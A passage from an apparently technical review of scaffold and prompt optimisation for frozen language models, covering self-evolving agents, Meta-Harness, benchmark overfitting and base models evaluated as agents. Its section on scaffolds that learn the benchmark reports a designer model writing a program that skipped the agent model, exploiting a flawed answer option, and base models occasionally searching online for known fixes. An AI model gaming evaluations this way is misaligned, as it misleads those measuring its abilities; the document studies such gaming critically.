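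In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of forgetting in "self-evolving" agents. They applied four methods to GPT-5.4 in two scaffolds, using banking and programming tasks, which produced 16 evolved agents. One of the methods was GEPA, and two of the others mainly re-engineer the agent's software. Each agent had eight attempts at every task. Every evolved agent solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved, but failed all eight attempts at some that the original had solved. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 points even though it lost ten tasks in this way.

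Some of that turnover is probably chance. An agent with a 10% chance of success on a task will solve it at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time, so two identical agents would differ on such a task in about half of all comparisons. The averages are less sensitive to chance, and GEPA barely changed them. Its four agents moved by between −1.8 and +2.7 points, after searches that cost roughly $1,600 to $2,400 each. Pass@8 rose for two agents and fell for two, which gives little sign of expansion. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared methods of this kind with using the same resources for more attempts. Wang and colleagues report that it found no consistent advantage for these methods and limited gains on new tasks.

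### Lessons that do not transfer

A lesson has to be general enough to apply to new tasks and specific enough to change what the model does. Wang and colleagues tested very general lessons by adding reminders to check tools and verify results. Average success changed by +0.4, −1.7, 0 and −4.2 points across the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark. Specific changes taken from the evolved agents beat the matching reminders in 15 of 16 cases.

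But specific lessons may fit only the practice tasks. Giummarra and colleagues also tested SkillOpt, which edits a file of advice and keeps an edit only if it improves the score on a selection set. On HotpotQA, the one edit it accepted for Qwen3.8-27B raised the selection-set score from 62.0% to 77.6% but lowered the score on new questions by 3.2 points.

Longer notes aren't always better. Zhang and colleagues accept that tasks like HotpotQA often need only brief instructions, and that one rule may be enough for a simple game. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore lets a model learn how to write its notes as well as what to put in them. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which makes long notes cheaper to reuse. In one test with GPT-5.1, this discount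 cut ACE's input cost by 82.6%.

### Models too weak to use their notes

Cai and colleagues suggest that their method helps only models that are already capable. As evidence, they report that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 27.5% on 51 web-search questions without lessons and 25.5% with them, but this is a difference of only one answer. The other Qwen models' small gains in mathematics are better evidence.

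Shalev and colleagues found that a much weaker model could still learn something. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both as the agent and to rewrite the agent's instructions. After each batch of three household tasks, the model read the records and revised the instructions, and the agent then tried new tasks once each. On tasks that involved cooling an object and putting it somewhere, success rose from 13.3% to 42.4%. This overstates the improvement, because they took the best of ten prompts from each run and reported its score on the same tasks they had used to choose it. But a gain of 29 points is probably too large to be luck alone.

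They then trained the note-writer by reinforcement learning and left the acting model frozen. Success on the cooling tasks rose further, to 49.2%, although the note-writer's training included no cooling tasks. On tasks that involved moving two objects, success rose from 34.6% to 42.5%. Like ActICL's trained example-selector, such a note-writer could also work with a model that cannot be trained. However, on the hardest task in another game, which required the agent to use a magic wand, the trained note-writer did worse than the untrained one when given three attempts at a time, and better when given five.

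## Software that searches for a better scaffold

Prompt optimisers and playbooks change the text that a frozen model reads. Software can also rewrite the scaffold's code, including its tools, its memory, the loop that calls the model and the rules for what goes into each prompt. The researchers who built SWE-agent revised their scaffold by hand, but a coding agent can now do much of the rewriting.

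Let M be the frozen model, S a scaffold, and x a task drawn from some range of tasks X. Running M inside S on task x produces a trajectory τ, which gets a score r(τ, x). The search looks for

S* = argmax_S E[ r(τ, x) ], with x ~ X and τ ~ p_M(S, x),

which is the scaffold with the highest average score. Only S varies, so a lock on the weights of M does not get in the way. Nobody can try every possible program or every possible task. In practice, the software tries a few dozen scaffolds on a limited set of tasks and keeps the one that does best. A much better scaffold may exist that it never tried, and the winner's score on those tasks may overstate how well it will do on others.

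### How Meta-Harness works

Earlier systems searched in similar ways. FunSearch evolves a single function inside a fixed program. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, by Hu, Lu and Clune, a language model programs whole new agents, drawing on those it has already discovered. AFlow searches over graphs of how the steps of a job connect.

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave the designer fewer rules and much more information. Their designer is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and the search works as follows:

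1. Software tests a few existing scaffolds on a set of search tasks. It saves their code, scores and full trajectories in a folder.
2. The designer looks through the folder with ordinary file commands and tries to work out why earlier scaffolds failed.
3. It writes a few new scaffolds, each a single Python file.
4. Software discards any that don't run, tests the rest on the search tasks, and adds the results to the folder. The designer then starts again at step 2.
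5. After a set number of rounds, the researchers keep the best scaffold and test it on new tasks.

A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Lee and colleagues chose the final scaffold by its score on the same tasks used in the search, while some later studies use a separate validation set.

The full trajectories were important. In a text classification test, the typical scaffold scored 50.0% when the designer could read them, 34.6% when the designer saw only the code and scores, and 34.9% when it also saw summaries written by a model. Summaries probably leave out the detail that explains a failure. In the most demanding experiment, the designer read a median of 82 files per round.

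On new examples from the same classification tasks, the best scaffold scored 48.6% with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 40.9% for an ACE playbook, and added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. In another experiment, the search produced a scaffold that looks up solved problems before attempting olympiad mathematics. This scaffold raised average accuracy across five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, although an ordinary keyword search over the same problems reached 37.5%.

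For agents, the main test was TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. One of the starting scaffolds was Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-built program that scored 74.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 33.7% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The search raised these scores to 76.4% and 37.6%. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so these modest gains might not carry over to other tasks.

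### Elicitation or expansion

Kim, Seo and colleagues (*Elicitation or Expansion?*, 2026) tested whether an optimised scaffold mainly helps a model succeed more often on tasks it can already solve or lets it solve new ones. They ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the designer, then gave each system 64 or 128 attempts at every test task. For comparison, they kept the original scaffold and used either a larger model from the same family or the same model set to reason for longer.

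One HotpotQA question required identifying the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold, based on GEPA's two-search program, had Qwen3-8B restate the question for its second search. In 128 attempts, it never found the passage about George Litto, the producer. The optimised scaffold instead had the model search for the name it had just found. It reached the passage in 125 of 128 attempts and gave the right answer in 122. This is expansion, at least when measured over 128 attempts. The model could already read and use such a passage, but the old scaffold had never put it in the context.

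Expansion was harder to find across whole groups of tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that each system solved at least once. The ranges cover two optimised scaffolds from separate searches.

| Tasks | Attempts | Original scaffold | Optimised scaffold | Stronger system, original scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a disease from symptoms | 64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Predicting criminal charges (LawBench) | 64 | 53.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
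| Predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction | 64 | 28.0% | 32.0% | 35.0% |
| Hard HotpotQA questions | 128 | 70.7% | 70.7–73.2% | 78.0% |
| Hard AppWorld tasks | 128 | 82.5% | 88.9–92.1% | 92.1% |

LawBench shows how much a single-attempt score can mislead. With the optimised scaffold, GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 rose from 18.9% to 44.0%, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 28% with the original scaffold. But when each system had 11 attempts, the larger model scored higher. With the optimised scaffold, the smaller model solved seven cases it had never solved with the original, but never solved four that it had sometimes solved before. About 21 of the 25 points gained came from cases it could solve with both scaffolds, so the optimised scaffold mostly elicited ability the model already had.

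The percentages for hard HotpotQA questions are consistent with a group of 41 questions, in which case the original system solved 29, the optimised systems solved 29 and 30, and Qwen3-32B solved 32. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions among the practice tasks. Pass@1 on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with Qwen3-32B's 59.5%, but the share solved within 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%. They also tested all 40 scaffolds from one of the searches, and none matched Qwen3-32B on hard questions at any number of attempts.

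The gains on hard AppWorld tasks were larger. The percentages are consistent with a group of 63 tasks, of which the optimised scaffolds solved four to six more than the original. Kim and colleagues suggest that scaffolds help more when a model interacts with an environment, because a better action brings in information the model would otherwise never see. In text classification, the scaffold can only rearrange information that is already there. This fits the *Blow Out* example, but it doesn't explain why hard HotpotQA questions, which also involve searching, improved so little. On AppWorld, having the same model reason for longer did at least as well as searching for a better scaffold.

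Some published gains may reflect changes in answer format rather than elicitation. HotpotQA's usual scoring requires an exact match, so "Marcy Playground was formed first" scores zero when the expected answer is "Marcy Playground". Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-8B under this scoring. A search could gain many points just by getting a model to write shorter answers, so Kim and colleagues used a more lenient test for the results above.

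### Search compared with retries

Searching for a scaffold takes many model runs, which could instead be used for extra attempts at the tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compared these options on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks. It gave each method five attempts or rounds per task and started from a scaffold with only a shell. The model being tested also designed the new scaffolds. The scores are averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

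| Method | No access to the tests | Solved at least once, with access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Search for one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Search for a separate scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the first column, the model had to choose among its own independent attempts, while the other methods used their final version. Retrying did best in both columns, with independent attempts leading in the first and repeated revision in the second. Searching for a shared scaffold without access to the tests made the models perform slightly worse than they had at the start.

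This comparison is a little unfair to the search, because a good scaffold can be reused on thousands of later tasks, while each new task needs its own retries. Performance on new tasks is the fairer test of reuse. When the search used 45 tasks for practice and 10 for choosing a winner, average success on the other 34 was 63.2% both before and after the search. With so few test tasks, the experiment could easily miss a gain of a few points, but it doesn't support claims of a large one.

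In the same study, rewriting the scaffold clearly helped on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 points with a good fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could update the scaffold's memory, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and other parts. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups, which all had a budget of 2,000 actions. The models wrote programs to compare successive images and keep track of routes, which raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score in one game from 11.8 to 100. These games give feedback after every move, and the models started with plenty of room to improve. Each scaffold was made for a single game, so the result shows that a frozen model can adapt during a long task, but not that search finds scaffolds that are better in general.

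In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a search that changed only the prompt text for a frozen model with 7 billion parameters. On the household game ALFWorld, the model completed 65.7% of 134 new tasks with a prompt optimised in four parts, and 64.2% with either the starting prompt or one optimised as a single piece, which is a statistical tie. The results tied because the researchers had divided 64 practice runs equally among the four parts, and 16 runs were too few for the optimiser to accept any change. They did not compare the search with retries.

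Using 32 runs on just the part about self-checking raised success to 76.1%. The new rules were to avoid repeating an action that had done nothing, to open closed containers before reaching into them, and to stop once the task was finished. With 64 runs on the same part, success was 72.4%, no longer a statistically significant gain. A similar attempt on a simulated shopping site found nothing worth changing.

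Search can also make a scaffold worse. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, tested several search methods on three widely used scaffolds, OpenCode, Codex and Pi, across four benchmarks. In half of the 24 cases involving Meta-Harness and another method, Self-Harness, the final scaffold scored lower on new tasks than the starting one. Some drops were small enough to be chance, such as one from 75.0% to 72.5%, but the largest was about ten points. These drops occurred despite budgets of up to 4,800 practice runs for Self-Harness and up to 660 for Meta-Harness. Each method kept its own budget, so the experiment does not compare them on equal terms. It also used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both designer and agent, and Meta-Harness may need a stronger designer.

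Xu and colleagues' own method, HarnessLens, never produced a scaffold that scored below the one it started with. It tests each change on the tasks it is meant to affect, and keeps the change only if the trajectories show that it caused the improvement. Average success rose from 41.8% to 47.5% with OpenCode, from 40.9% to 44.1% with Codex and from 45.5% to 49.7% with Pi. In several cases HarnessLens found no justifiable change and returned the original scaffold, which seems to account for much of its advantage.

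### Scaffolds that learn the benchmark

A search rewards whatever raises the score, including tricks that would be useless elsewhere. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided the gains from three search methods into parts. For each optimised scaffold, they built two more versions for comparison. One was the starting scaffold with as much computing per task as the optimised one used, for example by taking a vote over several attempts. The other was the optimised scaffold with its benchmark-specific tricks removed, which an AI agent identified and a person checked. If A(S) is the score of scaffold S, the total gain is the sum of

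- **extra computing:** A(start with more computing) − A(start)
- **overfitting:** A(optimised) − A(optimised without tricks)
- **the remainder:** A(optimised without tricks) − A(start with more computing).

Across 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. A better design could account for at most the remaining 32%, because some tricks may have gone unnoticed.

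The most extreme example came from ALFWorld, where Claude Opus 4.8 designed a scaffold for a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters. The code grew from 66 lines to 503, and it succeeded on every task used in the search without calling the Qwen model. Opus had written an ordinary program with a table of the usual locations of 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. The program also did very well on new ALFWorld tasks, since they followed the same patterns.

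It is debatable whether such a table counts as cheating, since knowing that tomatoes are often on the counter would also help a real household robot. But the program recognised tasks by their exact wording, so it would probably fail if someone phrased a request differently. Any agency it had also came from the designer's code rather than the frozen model.

In mathematics, all three search methods found a simpler trick. Of the 35 multiple-choice questions used in the search, 21 included the option that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved, and this option was always the right answer. The test questions had the same flaw. One optimised scaffold correctly answered all 53 test questions that included this option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't.

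Results on software repair looked better, because at least 54% of each significant gain on SWE-bench Verified was in the remainder. But two of the four scaffolds that Meta-Harness produced there did worse than the starting scaffold on new tasks. Choosing the winning scaffold on a separate validation set helped in 10 of 16 cases across all the benchmarks and hurt in the other six.

Testing a scaffold on new tasks may not reveal a trick that works throughout a benchmark, as the mathematics questions show. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes how a benchmark presents its tasks, but not the tasks themselves. On 21 software repair tasks, one optimised scaffold had gained 8.6 points over the original. Changing the formatting of the problem reports and the order of fields in the tools' output cut that gain to 3.8 points. The paper's own method runs a second agent during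 the search to look for such changes, and penalises scaffolds that depend on the original format. Its gain fell only from 11.4 points to 10.5. The exact figures are uncertain with so few tasks, but a repair agent that gets much worse when someone reorders the fields in a tool's output would be a poor choice for real work.

A scaffold can also fit its practice tasks too closely without any obvious trick. Kim and colleagues gave three new classification datasets to the scaffold that had done so well on criminal charges. Within 64 attempts, it solved 6 to 11 percentage points fewer examples than the original scaffold. The designer had written a rule that chose a prompt based on the number and length of the labels. One prompt allowed several labels, which makes sense when a defendant faces several charges. The rule chose the same prompt for customers' messages to a bank, where only one label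 could be right. When a customer in the United States asked for a new card, the model gave two labels and got the question wrong.

A search may never find one scaffold that suits every task. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 scaffolds for mathematical discovery, in which a model repeatedly improves a solution to a problem such as packing circles into a space. They ran four models on three problems with equal budgets, making over 3.1 million model calls. No scaffold was reliably best, and elaborate ones often did worse than simple ones. Starting several scaffolds and dropping those that made slow early progress worked better than picking one at random and sticking with it.

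### Large gains for small models

The results are much more impressive for small models doing routine work. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on seven business tasks, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to redesign the scaffold for each combination of model and task. They ran three searches per combination, each costing at most $20, and kept the best result. The table gives success on new examples before and after the redesign, along with Gemini's own success in the general-purpose scaffold.

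| Task | Gemma 4 (26B) | Qwen3-Coder (30B) | Ministral 3 (8B) | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing attendance records | 91.7% → 95.7% | 23.7% → 73.7% | 0.2% → 63.3% | 96.5% |
| Approving budgets | 75.0% → 98.3% | 61.0% → 79.3% | 28.8% → 53.7% | 97.3% |
| Monitoring stock levels | 5.0% → 58.9% | 9.4% → 96.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.7% |
| Finding faults in sensor data | 5.0% → 99.4% | 1.1% → 93.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 98.9% |
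| Writing tests for websites | 9.9% → 98.1% | 31.4% → 93.6% | 0.4% → 22.3% | 85.7% |
| Running an online shop | 1.1% → 45.6% | 1.1% → 24.4% | 5.6% → 5.6% | 76.7% |
| Restructuring code | 32.2% → 65.0% | 60.6% → 62.2% | 31.7% → 30.0% | 86.1% |
| Average | 31.4% → 80.2% | 26.9% → 74.8% | 9.5% → 25.0% | 89.7% |

The improvement was significant in 16 of the 21 combinations. With its new scaffolds, Gemma reached 89% of Gemini's average success at 4% of the cost.

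Yang, Zhao and colleagues did not compare the search with retries, but retries could not plausibly explain the largest gains. Gemma found the faults in sensor data in 5% of attempts. Even if its chance of success were the same on every task, which is when retrying helps most, Gemma would have needed about 100 attempts per task, and a perfect way of recognising a correct one, to reach 99.4%.

The changes were simple. For the sensor data, the designer cut the available tools from over 40 to seven, wrote a database query tool that kept long results out of the context, and told Gemma how the database named its tables. For budget approvals, it gave the model a step-by-step plan and added code that blocked it from sending the same message twice. As in the *Blow Out* example, much of this supplied information or removed obstacles, and the model still had to carry out each step.

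These gains probably differ so much from those on Terminal-Bench because each scaffold had to handle only one kind of job. A plan for approving budgets helps with nearly every budget, whereas the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks have little in common. Yang, Zhao and colleagues tested this by varying the number of workflows in two of their tasks. Average success with optimised scaffolds fell from 89.1% on the least varied versions to 68.0% on the most varied. The small models also started from much lower scores. When *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) tried ten redesigned scaffolds with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, none beat the model's starting score of 70.8%.

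But a low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain. Ministral, the weakest of the three, never succeeded at monitoring stock or finding sensor faults, whatever the designer tried. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with scaffolds that accumulate written skills, where the model decides which skill to open. On SWE-bench Verified, the best improvements were 19.3 percentage points for Qwen3-235B, 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, which had less room to improve. Qwen3-32B opened a relevant skill only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. When it did open one, it tended to stop following its instructions as the task went on.

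Yang, Zhao and colleagues chose their three models partly because the models follow instructions and use tools well, abilities that developers usually instil in post-training. Their results show how far a scaffold can take a small model that already has these abilities. A model without them may be unable to use the better scaffold, which is a warning for anyone who hopes to turn a frozen conversation model into an agent.

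### The designer is often a stronger model

In many of these experiments, a different model designed the frozen model's scaffold. Claude Opus 5 designed the one for Qwen3-8B, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the one for Ministral. In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026), two Claude models redesigned scaffolds for MiniMax M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Some of the resulting ability comes from the designer. The clearest example is the ALFWorld program that never called its model. Someone with a frozen model can therefore benefit from a stronger one while needing it only during the search, and can then run the finished scaffold on their own computer.

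It is unclear how strong the designer has to be. Yang, Zhao and colleagues tried Gemini 3 Flash, which allowed more rounds for the same money, and got worse scaffolds. Lin and colleagues found almost no difference between designers. On each of their three benchmarks, the average improvement varied by at most 3.1 points across seven designers, and Qwen3.5-9B wrote updates about as useful as those from Claude Opus 4.6. For one data-processing task, the two models wrote essentially the same procedure. The results may differ because the designers had different jobs. Lin and colleagues' designers wrote skills, prompts and memories but left the tools and the loop alone, which is easier than diagnosing and rewriting a whole program.

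A model can also improve its own scaffold. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) presents a system that does this. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve scaffolds, GLM-5.2 raised its overall score from 38.0% to 48.4% by improving its own scaffold. It reached only 42.7% when Qwen3.7-Max was the designer. With GLM-5.2 as the designer, the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 13.9% to 29.2%, still below GLM-5.2's starting score.

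## Base models run as agents, compared with their post-trained versions

The small models that gained most from redesigned scaffolds could already follow instructions and use tools, which they had probably learned in post-training. To find out how much their performance depends on that training, researchers have to test a base model as an agent.

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *APTBench* that it was "not feasible" to test base models on realistic agent tasks from start to finish, because the models struggle with complex instructions and long exchanges. They instead turned successful trajectories into short questions, such as which of several plans would be the best next step. A year later, several of the same researchers ran whole tasks by adapting existing scaffolds to base models without changing any weights (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before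 Post-Training*). They designed the method, Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation (ASAP), to help developers check a model's progress during pretraining.

### A log for the model to continue

Most scaffolds give the model instructions and require a reply in a fixed format. A base model only continues text, so ASAP presents the agent's record as a document that such a model might continue. The document has no system prompt and no markers to show whose turn it is.

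Each step in the document starts with the heading "Thinking" and ordinary prose, followed by a command between two tags and the command's output between two more. The model writes the prose and the command in a single generation. When it writes the tag that closes the command, the scaffold stops it, runs the command and adds the real output. Stopping the model there also keeps it from making up the output.

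The format greatly affects performance. Qin and colleagues compared four formats on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, with three attempts at each task. The table gives pass@1 for each format.

| Format of the record | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, a strict format for data | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Markdown, plain text with simple headings | 21.7% | 30.7% |
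| XML, with tags around every part | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Markdown for thoughts, XML tags for commands and output | 33.0% | 42.0% |

With the same weights and the same tasks, the Qwen model was more than seven times as successful with the mixed format as with JSON. Testing it only with JSON would have made it look barely able to act. Qin and colleagues suggest that the mixed format resembles the structured text and command logs common in pretraining data.

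ASAP's second technique is to start each task for the base model. The base model continued from the first three steps of a trajectory that a post-trained model (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7) produced on the same task. These steps might list the project's files and open a few that look relevant. The researchers checked that the steps didn't give away the solution, and stopped at three because longer openings sometimes included parts of the fix.

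The models can complete some tasks without borrowed steps, but they succeed more often with them. On the same 100 tasks, the Qwen model succeeded in 24.0% of attempts with no borrowed steps, 27.7% with one and 33.0% with three. MiMo's figures were 28.0%, 32.0% and 42.0%. Taking the steps from a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, changed the scores by at most three points.

It is unclear why they help, because they both show the base model how the log works and point it towards useful files. A worked example from a different task would separate these two effects. It would also be more practical, since few people would want to run a second agent at the start of every job.

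The third device is a hint for a model that gets stuck in one of two ways. If the model tries to submit its work before changing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission and returns a hint to edit at least one. If the model keeps repeating an action, the scaffold blocks the repetition and returns a hint to try a different approach. The scaffold gives each hint only once and never writes any part of the repair. The run ends if the model makes the same mistake again or reaches 30 steps.

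### How well base models act

Qin and colleagues ran six open base models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with eight attempts at each. They used two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, both open-source programs for coding agents. "A3B" in a model's name means that the model uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

| Base model | SWE-agent: pass@1 | Pass@8 | Solved all eight times | OpenHands: pass@1 | Pass@8 | Solved all eight times |
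|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 24.2% | 0 | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 0 | 4.7% | 18.2% | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 41.4% | 4 | 19.7% | 44.8% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 46.6% | 16 | 33.0% | 55.4% | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 67 | 39.2% | 61.8% | 69 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 82 | 37.5% | 60.8% | 70 |

The best of these models can work as agents: they navigate an unfamiliar project, change the code, run tests, and fix the bug in more than a third of their attempts. The weakest fix a bug only occasionally. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3.5-9B did far better than Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older model with three times as many parameters.

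The models also completed some tasks of other kinds. Their pass@1 ranged from 12.5% to 26.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the set of 89 long command-line tasks, and from 14.6% to 29.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent researches hard questions by searching through documents.

Base models could have cheated by looking up the original fixes online. Qin and colleagues searched the commands in 24,000 of the software repair runs and found that the model tried to reach the internet in only 0.6% of them. It seemed to be looking for a solution in just 17 runs. The models may still have remembered some of the fixes from pretraining.

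### Failures cluster on particular tasks

The average success rate hides how uneven these models are. With SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base succeeded in 34.23% of its attempts. If it had that same chance on every task and its attempts were independent, the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.3423)⁸ ≈ 0.965,

or 96.5%. The real figure was 56.2%. The share it solved all eight times would be 0.3423⁸, or about 0.0002, which is a tenth of one task out of 500. In fact it solved 67.

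The model solved 67 tasks on all eight attempts, 214 on some attempts and 219 on none. On the 214, it succeeded in about four of the eight attempts on average. Memorisation may account for some of the 67, since a model that had memorised a fix would probably produce it on most attempts.

Retries can help with the middle group if something can recognise a correct repair, but they do less for the tasks the model has never solved. Going from one attempt to two raised the share of tasks solved at least once by 8.6 points, from two to four by 7.3, and from four to eight by 6.1, so each extra point takes more attempts than the last. The 67 reliable tasks would suit unsupervised work only if an agent's builder could identify them in advance.

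Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Gemma4-26B-A4B-Base did worse. With SWE-agent, each solved almost a quarter of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but neither solved any task all eight times.

### What the post-trained versions do differently

Qin and colleagues also ran the post-trained versions of two of the models on SWE-bench Verified. The next table shows what the agents did and how often they succeeded.

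| Share of runs, except where noted | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: base | Post-trained | MiMo-V2.5: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Made a valid edit to the source code | 70.0% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 96.3% |
| Ran tests | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Made another valid edit after a failed test (share of such cases) | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
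| Submitted the work as finished | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
| Ended with no change to the code | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |

The base models already follow most of the routine. Qwen's base model ran tests in 86% of its runs. But when a test failed, it usually did not make another valid edit. The post-trained version made one twice as often. Yang and colleagues' GPT-4 Turbo agent had similar trouble recovering from failed edits, so the weakness is not limited to base models.

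The other large difference is how often the models submit their work. The two base models did so in only a fifth to a quarter of their runs, less often than they fixed the bug. The Qwen base model must have fixed the bug without submitting the result in at least 13.7% of all its runs, or two fifths of its successful ones. A benchmark can still credit these runs, because its tests check whatever changes the agent has left behind. In ordinary use, a person or a rule in the scaffold would have to decide when the work was done.

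The two base models also failed in different ways. On the 100-task subset, MiMo's base model made no change to the code in 101 of 300 runs, often after a long or repetitive search. When it did make a change, it was right 63.3% of the time. Qwen's base model made changes more often but was right only 43.6% of the time. It tended to edit the wrong part of the program or change too much, and 44 of its failed repairs broke something that had worked, compared with 20 of MiMo's. A scaffold that warned the agent when it was running out of steps might help MiMo start editing sooner, but it would do little for Qwen, whose main problem was the quality of its repairs.

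### How much of the gap comes from post-training

Qwen's base model fixed about 69% as many bugs as its post-trained version, and MiMo's about 51% as many. The base models had ASAP's log format, three borrowed steps and the hints, while the post-trained ones used SWE-agent in its original form. Because of this difference, the figures don't measure the share of an agent's ability that exists before post-training.

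The borrowed steps make the base models look better than they would alone. Leaving them out cut Qwen's score on the subset by about a quarter and MiMo's by a third. Qin and colleagues also chose the log format because it worked best for these base models, and they did not tune SWE-agent in the same way for the post-trained versions. So they call the comparison descriptive and do not treat it as a measure of post-training's effect.

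The Qwen base model solved 56.2% of tasks at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), more than the 49.4% its post-trained version solved in an average single attempt. Post-training could therefore have only made the model more consistent, which is elicitation. That explanation fits MiMo less well, because its post-trained version solved 74.0% of tasks in an average attempt, while the base model solved only 59.4% in eight. The post-trained version could therefore solve some tasks, at least 14.6% of the total, that the base model never solved. This is expansion when measured over eight attempts, though the different scaffolds may account for part of it and more attempts might have narrowed the difference.

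In another experiment, the researchers gave four of the base models the same light post-training (supervised fine-tuning on 70,000 examples) and ran them in SWE-agent. That is a small dataset by current standards; *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) fine-tunes on about 430,000 agent trajectories.

| Model | Pass@1: base | After fine-tuning | Pass@8: base | Pass@3 after fine-tuning |
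|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% | 46.6% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 19.6% | 24.2% | 31.8% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1% | 18.7% | 23.0% | 31.6% |

The two Qwen3.5 models gained only about three points, so a lock that prevented this particular fine-tuning would have made almost no difference to someone who knew how to use ASAP. The lock would have mattered a good deal for the two weaker models, which more than doubled their scores and, after fine-tuning, solved more tasks in three attempts than they previously had in eight.

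One possible explanation is that the Qwen3.5 models had already learned during pretraining much of what the light fine-tuning teaches. That would make them poor examples of models that nobody had trained to act as agents.

### What "base" means now

Developers no longer agree on what counts as a base model. When Arcee AI released Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, it published two base versions. Trinity-Large-Base was pretrained on the full 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is a copy of the weights saved 10 trillion tokens into the same run, before Arcee added any instruction data. Arcee describes TrueBase as "what many would consider a true base model". According to VentureBeat, developers typically add instruction data in the later phases of pretraining, so other companies' base models may well have been trained on it.

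Some also contain agent trajectories. Qin and colleagues used ASAP to test one of their own models, which has 30 billion parameters, as it went through five stages of pretraining.

| Stage | What the developers changed | Training context | Pass@1 at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Higher-quality text, with questions and answers and instruction data but no agent trajectories | 8,000 tokens | 10.2% |
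| 3 | Added agent-like trajectories | 32,000 tokens | 27.3% |
| 4 | Continued with trajectories | 128,000 tokens | 30.0% |
| 5 | Continued with trajectories | 256,000 tokens | 30.7% |

By the end of stage 2, 97.1% of the model's tool calls were valid, up from 79.8%, but only 36.3% of its runs produced a change that could be applied to the code. During stage 3, the share of runs that did so rose to 63.9%, and the model tested its work more and got stuck in loops less often. Between the middle and the end of stage 3, pass@1 on the software repairs rose by 4.35 points, while scores on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding changed by only 0.09 points.

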